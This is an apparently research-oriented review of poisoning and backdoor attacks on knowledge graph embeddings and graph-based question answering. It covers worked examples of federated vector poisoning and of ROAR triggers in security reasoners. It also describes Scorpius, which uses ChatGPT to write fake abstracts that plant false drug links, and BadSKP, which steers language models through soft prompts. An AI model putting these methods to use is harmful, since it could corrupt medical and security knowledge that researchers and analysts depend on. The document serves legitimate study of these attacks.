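| TransE | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

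Deletions on WN18RR greatly reduced the performance of three of the four models. Cosine similarity, which takes very little computation, worked as well as influence functions on DistMult and ComplEx. It hardly worked on ConvE, where gradient similarity worked best. Choosing deletions by inner product left DistMult's MRR at 0.89, probably because the inner product gives long vectors higher scores.

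Zhang and colleagues' direct deletion slightly outperformed every attribution measure on TransE, with an MRR of 0.54 on WN18RR. Against DistMult and ComplEx on the same graph, it did no better than deleting a random nearby fact.

A deletion can have such a large effect on WN18RR partly because the graph stores some facts in both directions. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model to choose the edit, gives an example. The target fact is that "feverish" is a derivationally related form of "pyrexia", and the language model chooses to delete the same fact with the two words swapped. DistMult gives both versions the same score, so training on the reversed fact supports the target as much as training on the target itself would. Deleting the reversed fact therefore removes most of the evidence for the target.

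Li and colleagues also retested the older attacks. Influence functions again worked on DistMult, lowering the MRR to 0.30 on WN18RR. On ConvE they left the MRR at 0.86, the same as a random deletion, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues had lowered it to 0.22. The attack may depend heavily on how the victim was trained or on how the attacker approximates the curvature.

### How much of the fall comes from retraining?

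On FB15k-237, random edits alone lowered the MRR by between 27% and 39%, and their location hardly mattered. Deleting a random fact from anywhere in the graph left DistMult's MRR at 0.68, while deleting a random fact next to the target left it at 0.66. It seems unlikely that an unrelated deletion could have such a large effect by changing the evidence for the target.

Retraining probably causes much of this fall. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) retrained seven kinds of embedding model on the same data with different random seeds. The overall MRR stayed about the same, but predictions for individual queries changed substantially. Changing only the order of the training facts caused about as much instability as changing every source of randomness at once. Editing the graph can also change that order.

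The targets all start in first place, so any change in their ranks lowers the MRR and makes instability look like an attack. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by using only facts that all four of their models ranked first, but random additions on FB15k-237 still left MRRs of 0.66 to 0.74.

Neither of Bhardwaj and colleagues' papers lists among its baselines a model retrained on the original graph with a new seed and measured on the same targets. This control would serve the same purpose as the clean-model control for backdoors. Without it, the best available comparison is with random edits, and the chosen additions on FB15k-237 gained only two to four points over those. Picking the best of seven measures could produce a gain that small by chance.

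For deletions on WN18RR, however, retraining can explain very little of a fall in MRR to 0.25, because deleting a random fact elsewhere in the graph left MRRs of 0.93 to 0.99.

### Promoting a rival fact

An attacker who can't delete facts from the graph can still lower a true fact's rank by raising a false one above it. In their paper on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that uses a knowledge graph of people and accounts to detect fraud. The model correctly predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe the mobster, but Karl wants it to link him to Bob, who is above suspicion.

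Karl can't simply add the fact that he is affiliated with Bob, because the filtered ranking would then leave Bob out. He has to add other facts from which the model will infer it. Embeddings can learn several kinds of inference, and each gives him a different way to do this (the relations here are partly invented):

| Pattern | What Karl adds |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) |
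| Inversion | (Bob, has_associate, Karl) |
| Composition | (Karl, pays_into, Account42) and (Account42, is_owned_by, Bob) |

Symmetry is the simplest case. In a two-dimensional DistMult model, let Karl be (1, 1), *affiliated_with* (1, 1), Joe (1, 0.5) and Bob (0.5, −0.5). Joe's score as Karl's affiliate is 1.5 and Bob's is 0. Karl adds the fact that Bob is affiliated with him, which also scores 0, so the model gives it a probability of 0.5.

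Training now raises that probability. If only Bob's vector moves, with a step size of 1, the first update adds (0.5, 0.5) to it and the second adds about (0.27, 0.27):

| | Bob's vector | Bob's score | Joe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (0.50, −0.50) | 0 | 1.5 |
| After one update | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| After two updates | (1.27, 0.27) | 1.54 | 1.5 |

Bob now ranks first and Joe second, although Joe's vector hasn't changed. DistMult always gives the added fact and the rival fact the same score, so this attack amounts to adding the rival fact in a form that the evaluation doesn't filter out.

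For inversion and composition, the attacker has to use the relations' learned vectors to find suitable ones. In TransE, two relations are inverses if their vectors add up to about zero, and they compose into a third relation if their vectors add up to something close to the third's vector. The other models use multiplication instead of addition.

The attacker also has to choose a rival entity. The researchers tried the entity ranked just below the true answer, the entity least similar to it, and an entity for which the model seems to break the pattern. For example, the model might score "Bob is affiliated with Karl" as likely but "Karl is affiliated with Bob" as unlikely.

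They attacked every test fact that the clean model ranked in the top ten, which came to between 1,195 and 1,369 facts on WN18RR, depending on the model. Each target had one rival for its head and one for its tail. Symmetry and inversion therefore needed two added facts per target, and composition needed four. This sounds like very little, but the attacks ran all at once, so even two facts per target could add up to 3% of the training data. The table gives the MRR on WN18RR for the most damaging version of each attack:

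| Model | Clean | Random additions | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Symmetry worked best on every model except TransE, where it tied for best with Zhang and colleagues' attack. On FB15k-237, it lowered the MRR from 0.61 to 0.46 for DistMult and from about 0.6 to between 0.51 and 0.53 for the other models. Inversion and composition did about as well as random additions on that dataset.

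Inversion was unlikely to work well on these two graphs because their creators had removed the inverse relations. On the original WN18, which still has them, inversion was the most effective attack on ComplEx, lowering its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84. Symmetry remained the most effective attack on the other three models.

The composition attack was meant to lower the target facts' MRR, but on TransE it raised it from 0.36 to 0.53. TransE represents composition naturally because it models two steps as the sum of two vectors. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the added examples helped the model learn the pattern in general, which improved its predictions for the targets as well as the rivals. The choice of rival could also make an attack fail, as when one version of the symmetry attack raised TransE's MRR to 0.57.

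The practical damage was probably smaller than the falls in MRR suggest. Symmetry reduced ConvE's Hits@1 by 0.61, from 0.89 to 0.28. If every fact that lost first place had dropped to second, the MRR would have fallen by half that amount, from 0.92 to about 0.61, which is what happened. So most of the targets seem to have dropped by just one place. An investigator who looked only at Karl's top match would miss Joe, but would still find him in the top ten.

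### Lowering a true fact and forcing a false one

The attacks so far are all evaluated by how far a true fact falls. Zhang and colleagues define their attack for both raising and lowering facts but test only lowering them. *RAG Safety* (2025) likewise describes earlier targeted attacks on knowledge graph embeddings as aiming to degrade link prediction.

Karl can push Joe out of first place by promoting whichever rival is easiest to promote. But to make the model predict a particular false fact, such as that a certain person is Joe's associate, an attacker has to make that person rank above every other candidate, and the FB15k-237 dataset has 14,541 entities.

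Pezeshkpour and colleagues found it easier to raise a false fact's score than to lower a true one's. They reason that other facts support the true fact, while nothing in the graph yet determines the false fact's score. But they always targeted the false fact ranked directly behind the true one, so their results don't show how far an attacker could raise the score of an unlikely fact.

The symmetry attack offers better evidence. Against DistMult on WN18RR, it worked best when the rival was the entity least similar to the true answer, lowering Hits@1 from 0.85 to 0.32. Most of those targets lost first place, probably to the rival. This suggests that one added fact can lift even an implausible false fact to the top, at least in a sparse graph and a model that gives a fact and its reverse the same score.

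Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the rivals' ranks but report only the relative increase in MRR. By that measure, a rival that climbed from 10,000th place to 100th would show a 99-fold increase while remaining far outside the top ten. The rivals' Hits@1 and Hits@10 would show more directly how often the model accepted the false fact.

Research on explaining predictions suggests another way to force a false fact. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) treats several of these attacks as explanation methods. A necessary explanation is a set of facts whose removal lowers a prediction's score, while a sufficient explanation is a set of facts that is enough on its own to produce the prediction. Researchers often test a sufficient explanation by attaching its facts to a new entity and checking whether that entity's score rises.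 An attacker could use the same procedure to find the facts that link Karl to Joe, then copy them onto an innocent customer.

Outside a benchmark, if nobody checks new entries, adding the false fact directly is simpler than making a model infer it, so an attacker might not need indirect methods. These methods matter when a moderator would reject the false fact but accept the facts that support it.

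### Attacks without a chosen target

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at predicting facts in general. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) choose edits using logical rules learned from the graph. One such rule is that someone born in a city was also born in the country where the city is located. To weaken such a rule, the attacker deletes facts that follow from it, such as a person's country of birth, leaving fewer examples of it in the training data.

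To choose which facts to add, the attacker takes rules that are already unreliable and makes them worse by replacing one relation with another. For example, if the new rule infers people's birthplaces from where they studied, the attacker adds the false birthplaces it implies. The attacker doesn't need the test facts or access to the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models, including two based on graph neural networks and two that learn logical rules. These Hits@10 results are for edits equal to 10% of the training facts:

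| Graph and model | Clean | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 48.2% | 45.4% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 40.4% | 38.5% | 37.5% | 40.9% | 38.3% |
| WN18RR, TransE | 49.9% | 45.2% | 42.4% | 47.1% | 43.2% |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 52.9% | 48.3% | 44.9% | 51.6% | 47.7% |
| WN18RR, RNNLogic (learns rules) | 52.5% | 46.6% | 36.3% | 50.0% | 42.7% |

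Deleting 10% of the facts in FB15k-237, about 27,000, lowered TransE's Hits@10 by only 3.4 points even with the most effective choice of facts. Random deletion alone caused most of that drop. The rule-based attack was much more effective against RNNLogic, which relies on the kind of rules the attack disrupts.

Zhao and colleagues also adapted the gradient- and cosine-based targeted attacks by aiming them at random training facts. For six of the seven models on WN18RR, the resulting deletions did less damage than random deletions. The test was hard for these attacks because they were designed for known targets and had to use TransE as a surrogate for every victim model.

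*Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (2025) tested models on knowledge graphs with facts added or deleted at random, and with false facts whose entities were of plausible types. Its new model, RelatE, consistently lost less MRR than TransE and was slightly more robust than RotatE. The edits were not optimised against the models, so the test measures resistance to messy data more than to an attacker.

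## Can an attacker poison a knowledge graph without access to the model?

An attacker can make a knowledge graph embedding accept a false fact without seeing the model's parameters, and sometimes without editing the graph. Most attacks on embeddings so far assume an attacker who can both read the model's learned vectors and write to its database, which few outsiders can do. But an outsider may be able to submit facts to an open graph, join a group of owners who train their models together, or publish text from which a program extracts facts.

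### Submitting facts that look plausible

Anyone can edit Wikidata, a large open knowledge graph, but other editors can undo the changes, so an obviously false claim wouldn't last long. *MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed for graphs like this. The attacker adds a chain of facts that each look reasonable, and the model infers a false claim from them.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to predict that Curie was born in Cairo. In the method Sharma and colleagues describe, the attacker first uses the Path Ranking Algorithm to find sequences of relations that could stand in for *bornIn*, such as *attendedSchool* followed by *locatedIn*, since many people go to school where they were born. The attacker then chooses an entity to link the two relations, which must suit both, so here it has to be a school. Among the paths that meet this condition, a gradient-based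 search finds the one that most raises the false fact's score. The gradients have to come from some model, presumably a surrogate that the attacker trains on the public graph.

TransE shows why a path can work. Let $\mathbf h$ be Curie, $\mathbf t$ Cairo, $\mathbf e$ the school, $\mathbf r$ *bornIn*, and $\mathbf r_1$ and $\mathbf r_2$ the two relations on the path. Then

$$\mathbf h+\mathbf r-\mathbf t = (\mathbf h+\mathbf r_1-\mathbf e) + (\mathbf e+\mathbf r_2-\mathbf t) + (\mathbf r-\mathbf r_1-\mathbf r_2)$$

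The left side is the error of the false fact. The right side adds the errors of the two planted facts and the gap between *bornIn* and the two-step path. If training reduces the planted facts' errors to 0.2 and 0.1, and the gap is 0.2, the false fact's error is at most 0.5. If the first planted fact's error stays at 1.5, the limit is 1.8, which guarantees very little.

*MaSS* makes a similar claim for models the attacker can't see: success depends on how plausible the facts on the path are. But at least for TransE, if the clean model already gives both planted facts a short distance and the relations match, the false fact must already have a short distance too, so the attack adds little. The attack is most useful when a path looks sensible to an editor but scores badly in the clean model. To distinguish these cases, experimenters have to report the false fact's rank before the attack.

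*MaSS* tests its attack on six typical embedding models and reports that it was effective without access to any of them. This is a better result than the earlier composition attack would suggest, since that attack also added two-step paths but had a weak effect. However, the composition attack tried to lower the ranking of a true fact, whereas *MaSS* tries to make the model predict a chosen false one.

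*MaSS* counts its attack as stealthy if the model still works normally on other queries, which is as weak a test as a small drop in benign performance. The rules about entity types are also weak, since they would reject a lamp as a birthplace but accept any school in Cairo. An editor who asked for a source would probably still catch the claim, so the attack is better suited to evading automatic checks than human ones.

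*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) also describes an attack that doesn't use the model. The attacker learns logical rules from the training data and uses them to find facts that explain a prediction. If one rule is that spouses live in the same city, Marie Curie's marriage to Pierre and his home in Paris explain a prediction that she lives in Paris. The attacker deletes or alters one of the facts in the explanation with the highest confidence.

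Both methods need a copy of the training graph. Anyone can download Wikidata, but a bank's graph of customers and accounts is usually private, so a model-agnostic method doesn't help an attacker much there.

### Poisoning a shared vector

Federated training lets several clients, such as hospitals, train embeddings together without showing each other their records. In a common design called FedE, each client trains on its own triples and sends its entity vectors to a central server, but keeps its triples and relation vectors private. The server averages the vectors for each entity and returns the result, and the clients train again.

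An attacker therefore can't add a false triple to another hospital's graph, but can still influence its entity vectors. *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) uses this to make a victim client predict chosen false facts:

1. The attacker infers which relations the victim's graph contains. In TransE, a tail's vector minus its head's is roughly the relation's vector, so pairs that share a relation have similar differences, and the entity vectors alone can give relations away.
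2. The attacker makes up false facts that use those relations.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate, which the paper calls a shadow model, on the false facts. This shows which entity vectors would make them plausible.
4. The attacker sends poisoned updates into the averaging and adjusts them from round to round.

The last step matters because the victim keeps training on true facts, which pulls the vectors back. In a simplified TransE model where every vector is a point on a line, suppose a drug is at 0, the disease it treats is at 0.5, and the attacker's chosen disease is at 1. The relation *treats* adds 0.5 to the drug's position. The false disease ranks above the true one once the drug moves past 0.25.

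Suppose there are three clients, one of them malicious, and that each round of honest training halves the drug's distance from 0. If the attacker always sends 0.5, the position at which the false fact would fit perfectly, the victim's drug never gets past 0.125. The attacker has to overshoot:

| Round | Attacker sends | Server's average | Victim's drug after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
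| 2 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The false fact wins in the third round. To keep it ahead, the attacker must keep sending values above 1. With 100 clients instead of three, they would have to be above 25, which a server could easily notice. A rare entity is an easier target if the server averages it only over the few clients that have it.

The paper reports a 100% success rate against TransE on WN18RR, with almost no change in performance on the original task. But WN18RR favours the attacker because its entities have few training facts, and even fewer once the experimenters divide the graph among clients. Honest training therefore has little data to correct a vector that the attacker has moved.

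It also matters whether the attacker is a client or the server. The server averages a malicious client's updates with those from honest clients, but a malicious server can skip the averaging and send the victim any vector. The paper's abstract attributes the 100% to "the attacker" without specifying which, so the figure can't be assumed to be the success rate of one dishonest hospital among many.

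Fact-checking does not detect this attack, because the victim's graph contains no false triples and the error is only in the vectors. The victim could probably remove the error by leaving the group and retraining from scratch on its own data, but it would then lose the benefit of joint training. The attacker's main obstacle is joining the group, since a group of hospitals presumably knows its members.

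### Writing a paper for a program to read

Programs build many biomedical knowledge graphs by extracting facts from published papers, so an attacker who can't edit the graph can try to poison it by writing a paper. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024) with Scorpius, a system that generates a single false abstract to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease.

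The knowledge graph comes from 3,818,528 abstracts in Medline, a database of biomedical papers. Software marks the drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence and finds the words that connect them grammatically. A lookup table then translates those words into a relation. The graph has 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

When papers imply different relations between the same two entities, the graph records the most common one. This gives some protection to well-studied pairs. But if no real paper connects a pair, the false abstract is the only evidence, and one sentence in it can create a link.

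Before testing the whole attack, Yang and colleagues tested its parts. They first added one link by hand between each promoted drug and its target disease, then retrained DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. The share of drugs ranked in the top ten for their target disease rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%. ConvE was the least affected, which Yang and colleagues attributed to its many shared parameters.

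Retraining instability can't explain changes this large, because it would rarely move a drug from far down the list to the top. But the test ranked drugs and diseases that were already linked in the models' training data. A discovery tool that lists only unrecorded treatments, as the filtered ranking does, might leave those drugs out.

They then tested whether a program would extract a planted link from text. For 2,000 unconnected drug-disease pairs, they took a real abstract and swapped in the pair's names. Four extraction programs each found a link for at least 30% of the pairs. When they replaced 60% of the words to get past plagiarism checks, the programs still found links for at least 20%.

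### How Scorpius chooses its lie

A direct link between the drug and the disease may be too easy to spot, so Scorpius considers links among about 20 nodes near the drug and 20 near the disease. It gives each candidate link two scores. The poisonous score uses an influence function to estimate how much the link would help the target, and the concealing score is the link's plausibility in the current model. Scorpius converts both scores to probabilities and multiplies them. For example, a direct link with 0.6 for effect and 0.1 for plausibility would have a product of 0.06, so it would rank below an indirect link with 0.3 and 0.5, whose product would be 0.15.

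In one of the paper's examples, the drug is pregabalin, a treatment for nerve pain, and the disease seems to be pterygium, a growth on the eye. The abstract that Scorpius produces describes pregabalin as an inhibitor of the protein elastin in a study of mice with clogged arteries. This adds a false link from the drug to the elastin gene, through which the embedding connects the drug to the disease. The abstract doesn't mention eyes, so a reader looking for false claims about pterygium would miss it.

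To write the abstract, Scorpius takes a real sentence that expresses the right relation and replaces the names. ChatGPT expands it into an abstract. BioBART, a smaller biomedical language model, then rewrites parts of the result, partly because ChatGPT sometimes changes the planted sentence so that the extraction program may miss the link.

Adding one abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. Yang and colleagues tested 400 pairs, matching each of the 80 drugs that appear most often in Medline with five random diseases. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, so using common drugs made the test harder. However, the 71.3% seems to describe drugs that were already in the top 1,000 of 16,468, so it is weaker evidence about drugs that start lower.

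They also tried to promote a drug for all diseases at once, which was much harder with one abstract. For this test they ranked drugs by PageRank, which rates a node higher when important nodes link to it. I'd be careful with these results even where the rank rose, because PageRank measures how central a drug is in the graph, not what it treats.

Scorpius needs less access than the attacks that edit triples directly, but it still computes both of its scores from embeddings of the clean graph. Yang and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows the owner's filter and discards any link it would reject. Medline is public, so an outsider could rebuild a graph like theirs. A drug company that adds private data or uses a different model would be harder to attack. Researchers could test how much harder by choosing links with one embedding model and ranking drugs with another.

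### Would the false link survive?

Yang and colleagues tested their main filter, which removes extracted links that look unreliable, at three levels of strictness. At the low and medium levels, the promoted drugs still rose substantially in the ranking. At the high level, the attack had much less effect, but the filter also rejected many real links and made the graph worse at ranking drugs. This trade-off is hard to avoid, because a model trained on earlier knowledge can also score a real discovery as implausible.

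Reading the text instead of checking the links worked poorly. When GPT-4 judged the abstracts, 78.2% of the malicious ones passed even a strict setting. Human evaluators couldn't easily tell them from abstracts that people had written. (The paper also points to their low perplexity, meaning that a language model finds the wording predictable, but Scorpius picks the version with the better perplexity, so the human test is the more convincing one.)

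A graph built from a year of bioRxiv, a server for biology papers that haven't been peer reviewed, was easier to poison than a Medline graph with the same number of nodes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers. Another explanation is that the Medline graph, which draws on far more papers, has more links per node, and an entity with many links is harder to manipulate. Comparing graphs with the same number of links as well as nodes would help settle this. Larger graphs with more types of node were also harder to poison, although the attack still worked on one with 120,000 nodes when the filter was lenient.

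None of these tests covers getting a fake paper into the literature, which may be the hardest step for a real attacker. Yang and colleagues added the abstract directly to the database, whereas an attacker would have to get a paper into a journal that Medline indexes, or at least onto a preprint server. Journal reviewers see a whole paper with methods and data, not just a fluent abstract. The 71.3% therefore applies only if the paper is published. Retracting the paper later may not help until the graph's owner removes it and retrains the model.

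Yang and colleagues don't describe any real case of such poisoning, but they do show that people act on graphs of this kind. Researchers used the Standigm ASK system to look for treatments for a lung disease, and the company MindRank used the PharmKG graph to help find a drug candidate. A drug candidate based on a false link would still have to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials, so wasted research seems more likely than harm to patients.

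These graphs can also be used to check language models' answers. Hackaday's *examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports on work by Alber and colleagues, who found that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made false medical statements likely. Their remedy is to compare the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph. If the same false claim had entered that graph through a published abstract, it could pass the check.

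*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examines corrupted graphs that AI agents use for reasoning. Some question-answering systems also build a graph from documents and have a language model answer from it. Planting a passage that simply states a false answer tends to work badly against these systems, because they break the text into facts and connect them with the other facts they have extracted. An attacker can instead invent a series of events that leads from the true fact to the false one, so that the graph appears to record a change in the world rather than a contradiction.

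## Can a knowledge graph system carry a hidden trigger?

An attacker has nowhere to put a trigger in a plain knowledge graph embedding. After training, a model such as TransE or DistMult only looks up stored vectors, so the query (Marie Curie, bornIn, ?) gets the same ranking every time. If an attacker poisons the graph so that Cairo comes first, every user gets Cairo until the owner retrains on clean data. Adding facts about Curie to the graph after training doesn't change the ranking, because the model no longer uses the graph.

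Every question about Marie Curie's birthplace mentions her, so if an attacker called her the trigger, nobody could ask the question without it. The change would also be fairly easy to find, because an owner with a clean model for comparison could ask both models every possible question about a missing tail. FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, which makes about 3.4 million such questions.

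No published attack seems to plant a trigger in a plain embedding model. In a survey of the literature up to September 2024, Sharma and colleagues found only one attack, ROAR, that tampers with users' queries. *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) divides existing attacks into those that change predictions the attacker has chosen and those that lower overall accuracy, with no category for backdoors.

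### Systems with room for a trigger

Some models compute an entity's vector from its neighbours, so they can score entities that joined the graph after training. An attacker could probably adapt the shared-node trigger that Sun and colleagues used on ordinary graphs. For example, if a bank's model predicts which customers are low-risk, the attacker could poison the training data so that customers with an account at one tiny branch count as low-risk, then later open an account there. The same customer would get the normal prediction without that account, so this would be a true backdoor. Nobody seems to have tested this attack on a knowledge graph.

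The published attacks target two other types of system. The first, multi-step reasoners, answer questions that combine several facts, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. The second, language models joined to a graph, read a different part of the graph for each question.

### One security question, attacked three ways

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROAR, an attack on multi-step reasoners. In its main example, a security analyst asks how to stop malware that launches DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic, and that targets BusyBox, a set of software tools common on small internet devices. The reasoner computes where malware linked to BusyBox and malware linked to DDoS should each lie in the embedding space. It combines the two results into one position, applies the relation *mitigate-by*, and returns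 the remedy closest to the result. Here the malware is probably Mirai, and the remedy is to reset the device's credentials.

The attacker wants the reasoner to recommend a credential reset for all malware that targets BusyBox. This is bad advice for dealing with BrickerBot, which permanently disables devices.

In a simplified version, the remedies sit on a line, with a credential reset at 0 and reinstalling the device's software at 1. Each clue has a position on the line, and the reasoner averages the positions and picks the nearer remedy. The reinstallation remedy and the numbers are invented, and real reasoners combine clues with trained neural networks. BusyBox is at 0.4, because several kinds of malware target it, and PDoS is at 1.

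| Query | Positions | Average | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.4, 1 | 0.70 | reinstall |
| False facts about BusyBox | −0.2, 1 | 0.40 | reset |
| Extra clue | 0.4, 1, 0 | 0.47 | reset |
| False facts and extra clue | −0.2, 1, 0 | 0.27 | reset |
| False facts, second genuine clue | −0.2, 1, 1 | 0.60 | reinstall |

False facts move BusyBox's position and so affect every query that mentions it, while an extra clue affects only the query that contains it. The last row shows why a detailed query is harder to attack, a pattern Xi and colleagues also found in their experiments.

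To choose the false facts, the attacker trains a surrogate reasoner on a partial copy of the graph, with 50% to 70% of its facts in the main tests. The attacker then adjusts the vectors of the trigger's entities and their neighbours to minimise

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q\in Q^*}\,\Delta(\psi(q), \mathbf a^*)}_{\text{queries with the trigger}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q\notin Q^*}\,\Delta(\psi(q), \mathbf a_q)}_{\text{other queries}}$$

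Here $\psi(q)$ is the position the reasoner computes for a query, $\Delta$ is a distance, and $\mathbf a^*$ and $\mathbf a_q$ are the vectors of the attacker's answer and the correct answer. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker prioritizes keeping the answers to other queries correct. The two terms correspond to the two parts of the definition of a backdoor.

Next, the attacker looks for facts that fit the adjusted vectors and adds the best 100. To look plausible, each fact must use a relation that already links entities of the same two categories somewhere in the graph. The 100 additions equal about 0.01% of the security graph's 996,000 facts.

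The attacker chooses the extra clues by working backwards from the desired answer. In one example, a credential reset mitigates malware called Miori, and Miori launches remote code execution attacks, so the attacker uses signs of such an attack as the clue. The attacker can add up to two clues but cannot remove any. Malware writers could plant such clues by making their malware show additional behaviour, which an analyst might then include in the query.

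### What each route achieved

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on a security graph, a medical graph, Freebase and WordNet. The default trigger was Google Chrome in the security graph and a sore throat in the medical one. They chose target answers that the clean reasoner ranked low. On Freebase, for example, the attack aimed to make questions involving "Doctor of Medicine" return *The Communist Manifesto*. The table gives the share of triggered queries with the attacker's answer in the top five. For comparison, it includes the better of two earlier embedding attacks they adapted, one of them from Zhang and colleagues.

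| Question about | No attack | Earlier attack | False facts | Extra clues | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5% | 12% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Mitigation | 4% | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Diagnosis | 2% | 22% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Treatment | 10% | 36% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Freebase | 0% | 13% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| WordNet | 0% | 25% | 50% | 85% | 86% |

The paper's headline success rate of 97% for treatments is the share of queries that returned the attacker's answer in the top five. That answer came first for at most 71% of treatment queries, because its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.71 and the share of first places can't exceed the MRR. For questions about mitigation, false facts alone gave an MRR of 0.41, so they put the attacker's remedy first at most 41% of the time.

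An attacker can also use ROAR to try to push the correct answer out of the top results without promoting a particular replacement. The combined attack cut the share of vulnerability questions with a correct answer in the top five from 98% to 6%.

The results depend on how much the attacker knows. In the main tests, the surrogate used the same type of embedding as the victim. When the types differed, false facts alone raised the attacker's top-five rate for vulnerability questions by only 14 points, down from 50. The combined attack still raised it by 34 points. Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR transfers between models, which seems fair for the combined attack but generous for false facts alone.

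### Is ROAR a backdoor?

Extra clues worked better than false facts on all six types of question, even though they change neither the graph nor the model. Using them alone is therefore an evasion attack, and its results serve as a rough clean-model control for the combined attack, which did only 1 to 15 points better. The control is rough because the attacker in the combined attack chooses new clues after poisoning the graph. A proper control would test those new clues on a clean reasoner.

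Restructuring a question can greatly reduce a system's accuracy even without a hostile clue. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, restructured questions without changing their correct answers. On a set of complex questions, this cut the accuracy of GNN-RAG, which applies a graph neural network to a retrieved part of the graph, from 52.9% to 0.68%. When they paired the restructured questions with the parts of the graph retrieved for the originals, accuracy was 52.76%, so retrieval caused almost all of the failure. These attacks cause wrong answers but don't let the attacker choose them. Because restructuring alone can cause errors, anyone who tests a trigger that changes a question's structure should also test a harmless change of the same kind.

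ROAR's false facts come closer to a backdoor because they work on many questions that contain the trigger and lowered MRR and the top-five rate on other questions by at most five points. That average may hide larger errors on questions about Chrome's neighbours in the graph, whose vectors probably move the most.

The trigger is also an ordinary part of the user's question. Someone who needs advice about Chrome has to mention Chrome, so everyone who asks about it is exposed, and the attacker can't choose when the attack happens. In practice, this is targeted poisoning of a whole topic. It is better hidden than a single changed fact, because a tester would have to think to ask about that topic.

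### Steering a language model through the graph

Question-answering systems that combine a language model with a knowledge graph usually retrieve the facts around the entity in the question and write them out as text. Some also run a graph neural network over those facts and convert the result into a soft prompt, a vector that the language model receives before the text as if it were another word. *BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) attacks the soft prompt.

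The trigger is an entity such as Cornell University. The attacker adds up to 15 nodes linked to Cornell and appends text to the descriptions of Cornell and the new nodes. Any question about Cornell should then produce a refusal or an irrelevant answer.

To cause refusals, the attacker collects prompts that the language model refuses to answer and averages the model's internal states just before it replies. The attacker then adjusts the vector of a poisoned node until the soft prompt pushes the model towards that average state. Next, the attacker searches for words whose encoding is close to the adjusted vector, using candidates from a small language model to keep the text fairly fluent. To cause irrelevant answers, the attacker instead aims for the opposite of the state that the clean system would reach.

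Adding more poisoned nodes makes the attack stronger because the soft prompt summarises all the retrieved nodes. If a system averaged 20 nodes, one poisoned node would contribute 5% of the average. Adding 15 more poisoned nodes would bring the total to 16 out of 35, or 46%.

Lyu and colleagues test two settings:

- **Frozen:** The attacker changes only the graph. The language model and the module that produces the soft prompt are clean.
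- **Trojaned:** The attacker also trains the soft-prompt module and supplies it to the victim, who fine-tunes it on clean data. To help the backdoor survive, the attacker trains the module so that updates for ordinary questions and updates for the backdoor point in similar directions.

In both settings, the attacker knows the retrieval method, the soft-prompt module and the language model, which Lyu and colleagues describe as a worst case. This knowledge is hard to get, though less so when the system is built entirely from public components.

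### Results, and why planted instructions often fail

The main experiments used Llama 2 with two systems, G-Retriever and GNP, and tested four trigger entities with 300 questions each. The table gives the range of success rates across the four entities in the frozen setting. For each entity, the text-only column reports the more successful of two attacks. One appends a fixed instruction to the poisoned nodes, and the other optimises the appended text without targeting the soft prompt.

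| System and goal | Text only | BadSKP |
|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever, refusal | 0–3% | 93–100% |
| G-Retriever, irrelevant answer | 51–62% | 88–100% |
| GNP, refusal | 0–13% | 70–88% |
| GNP, irrelevant answer | 79–88% | 80–91% |

The refusals are strong evidence that the soft prompt gives attackers a separate way to compromise the system. The irrelevant answers are harder to interpret because the clean systems got between 27% and 45% of ordinary questions wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often their answers about the trigger entity would count as irrelevant. Against GNP, BadSKP beat the better text-only attack by at most 11 points and tied with it for one entity.

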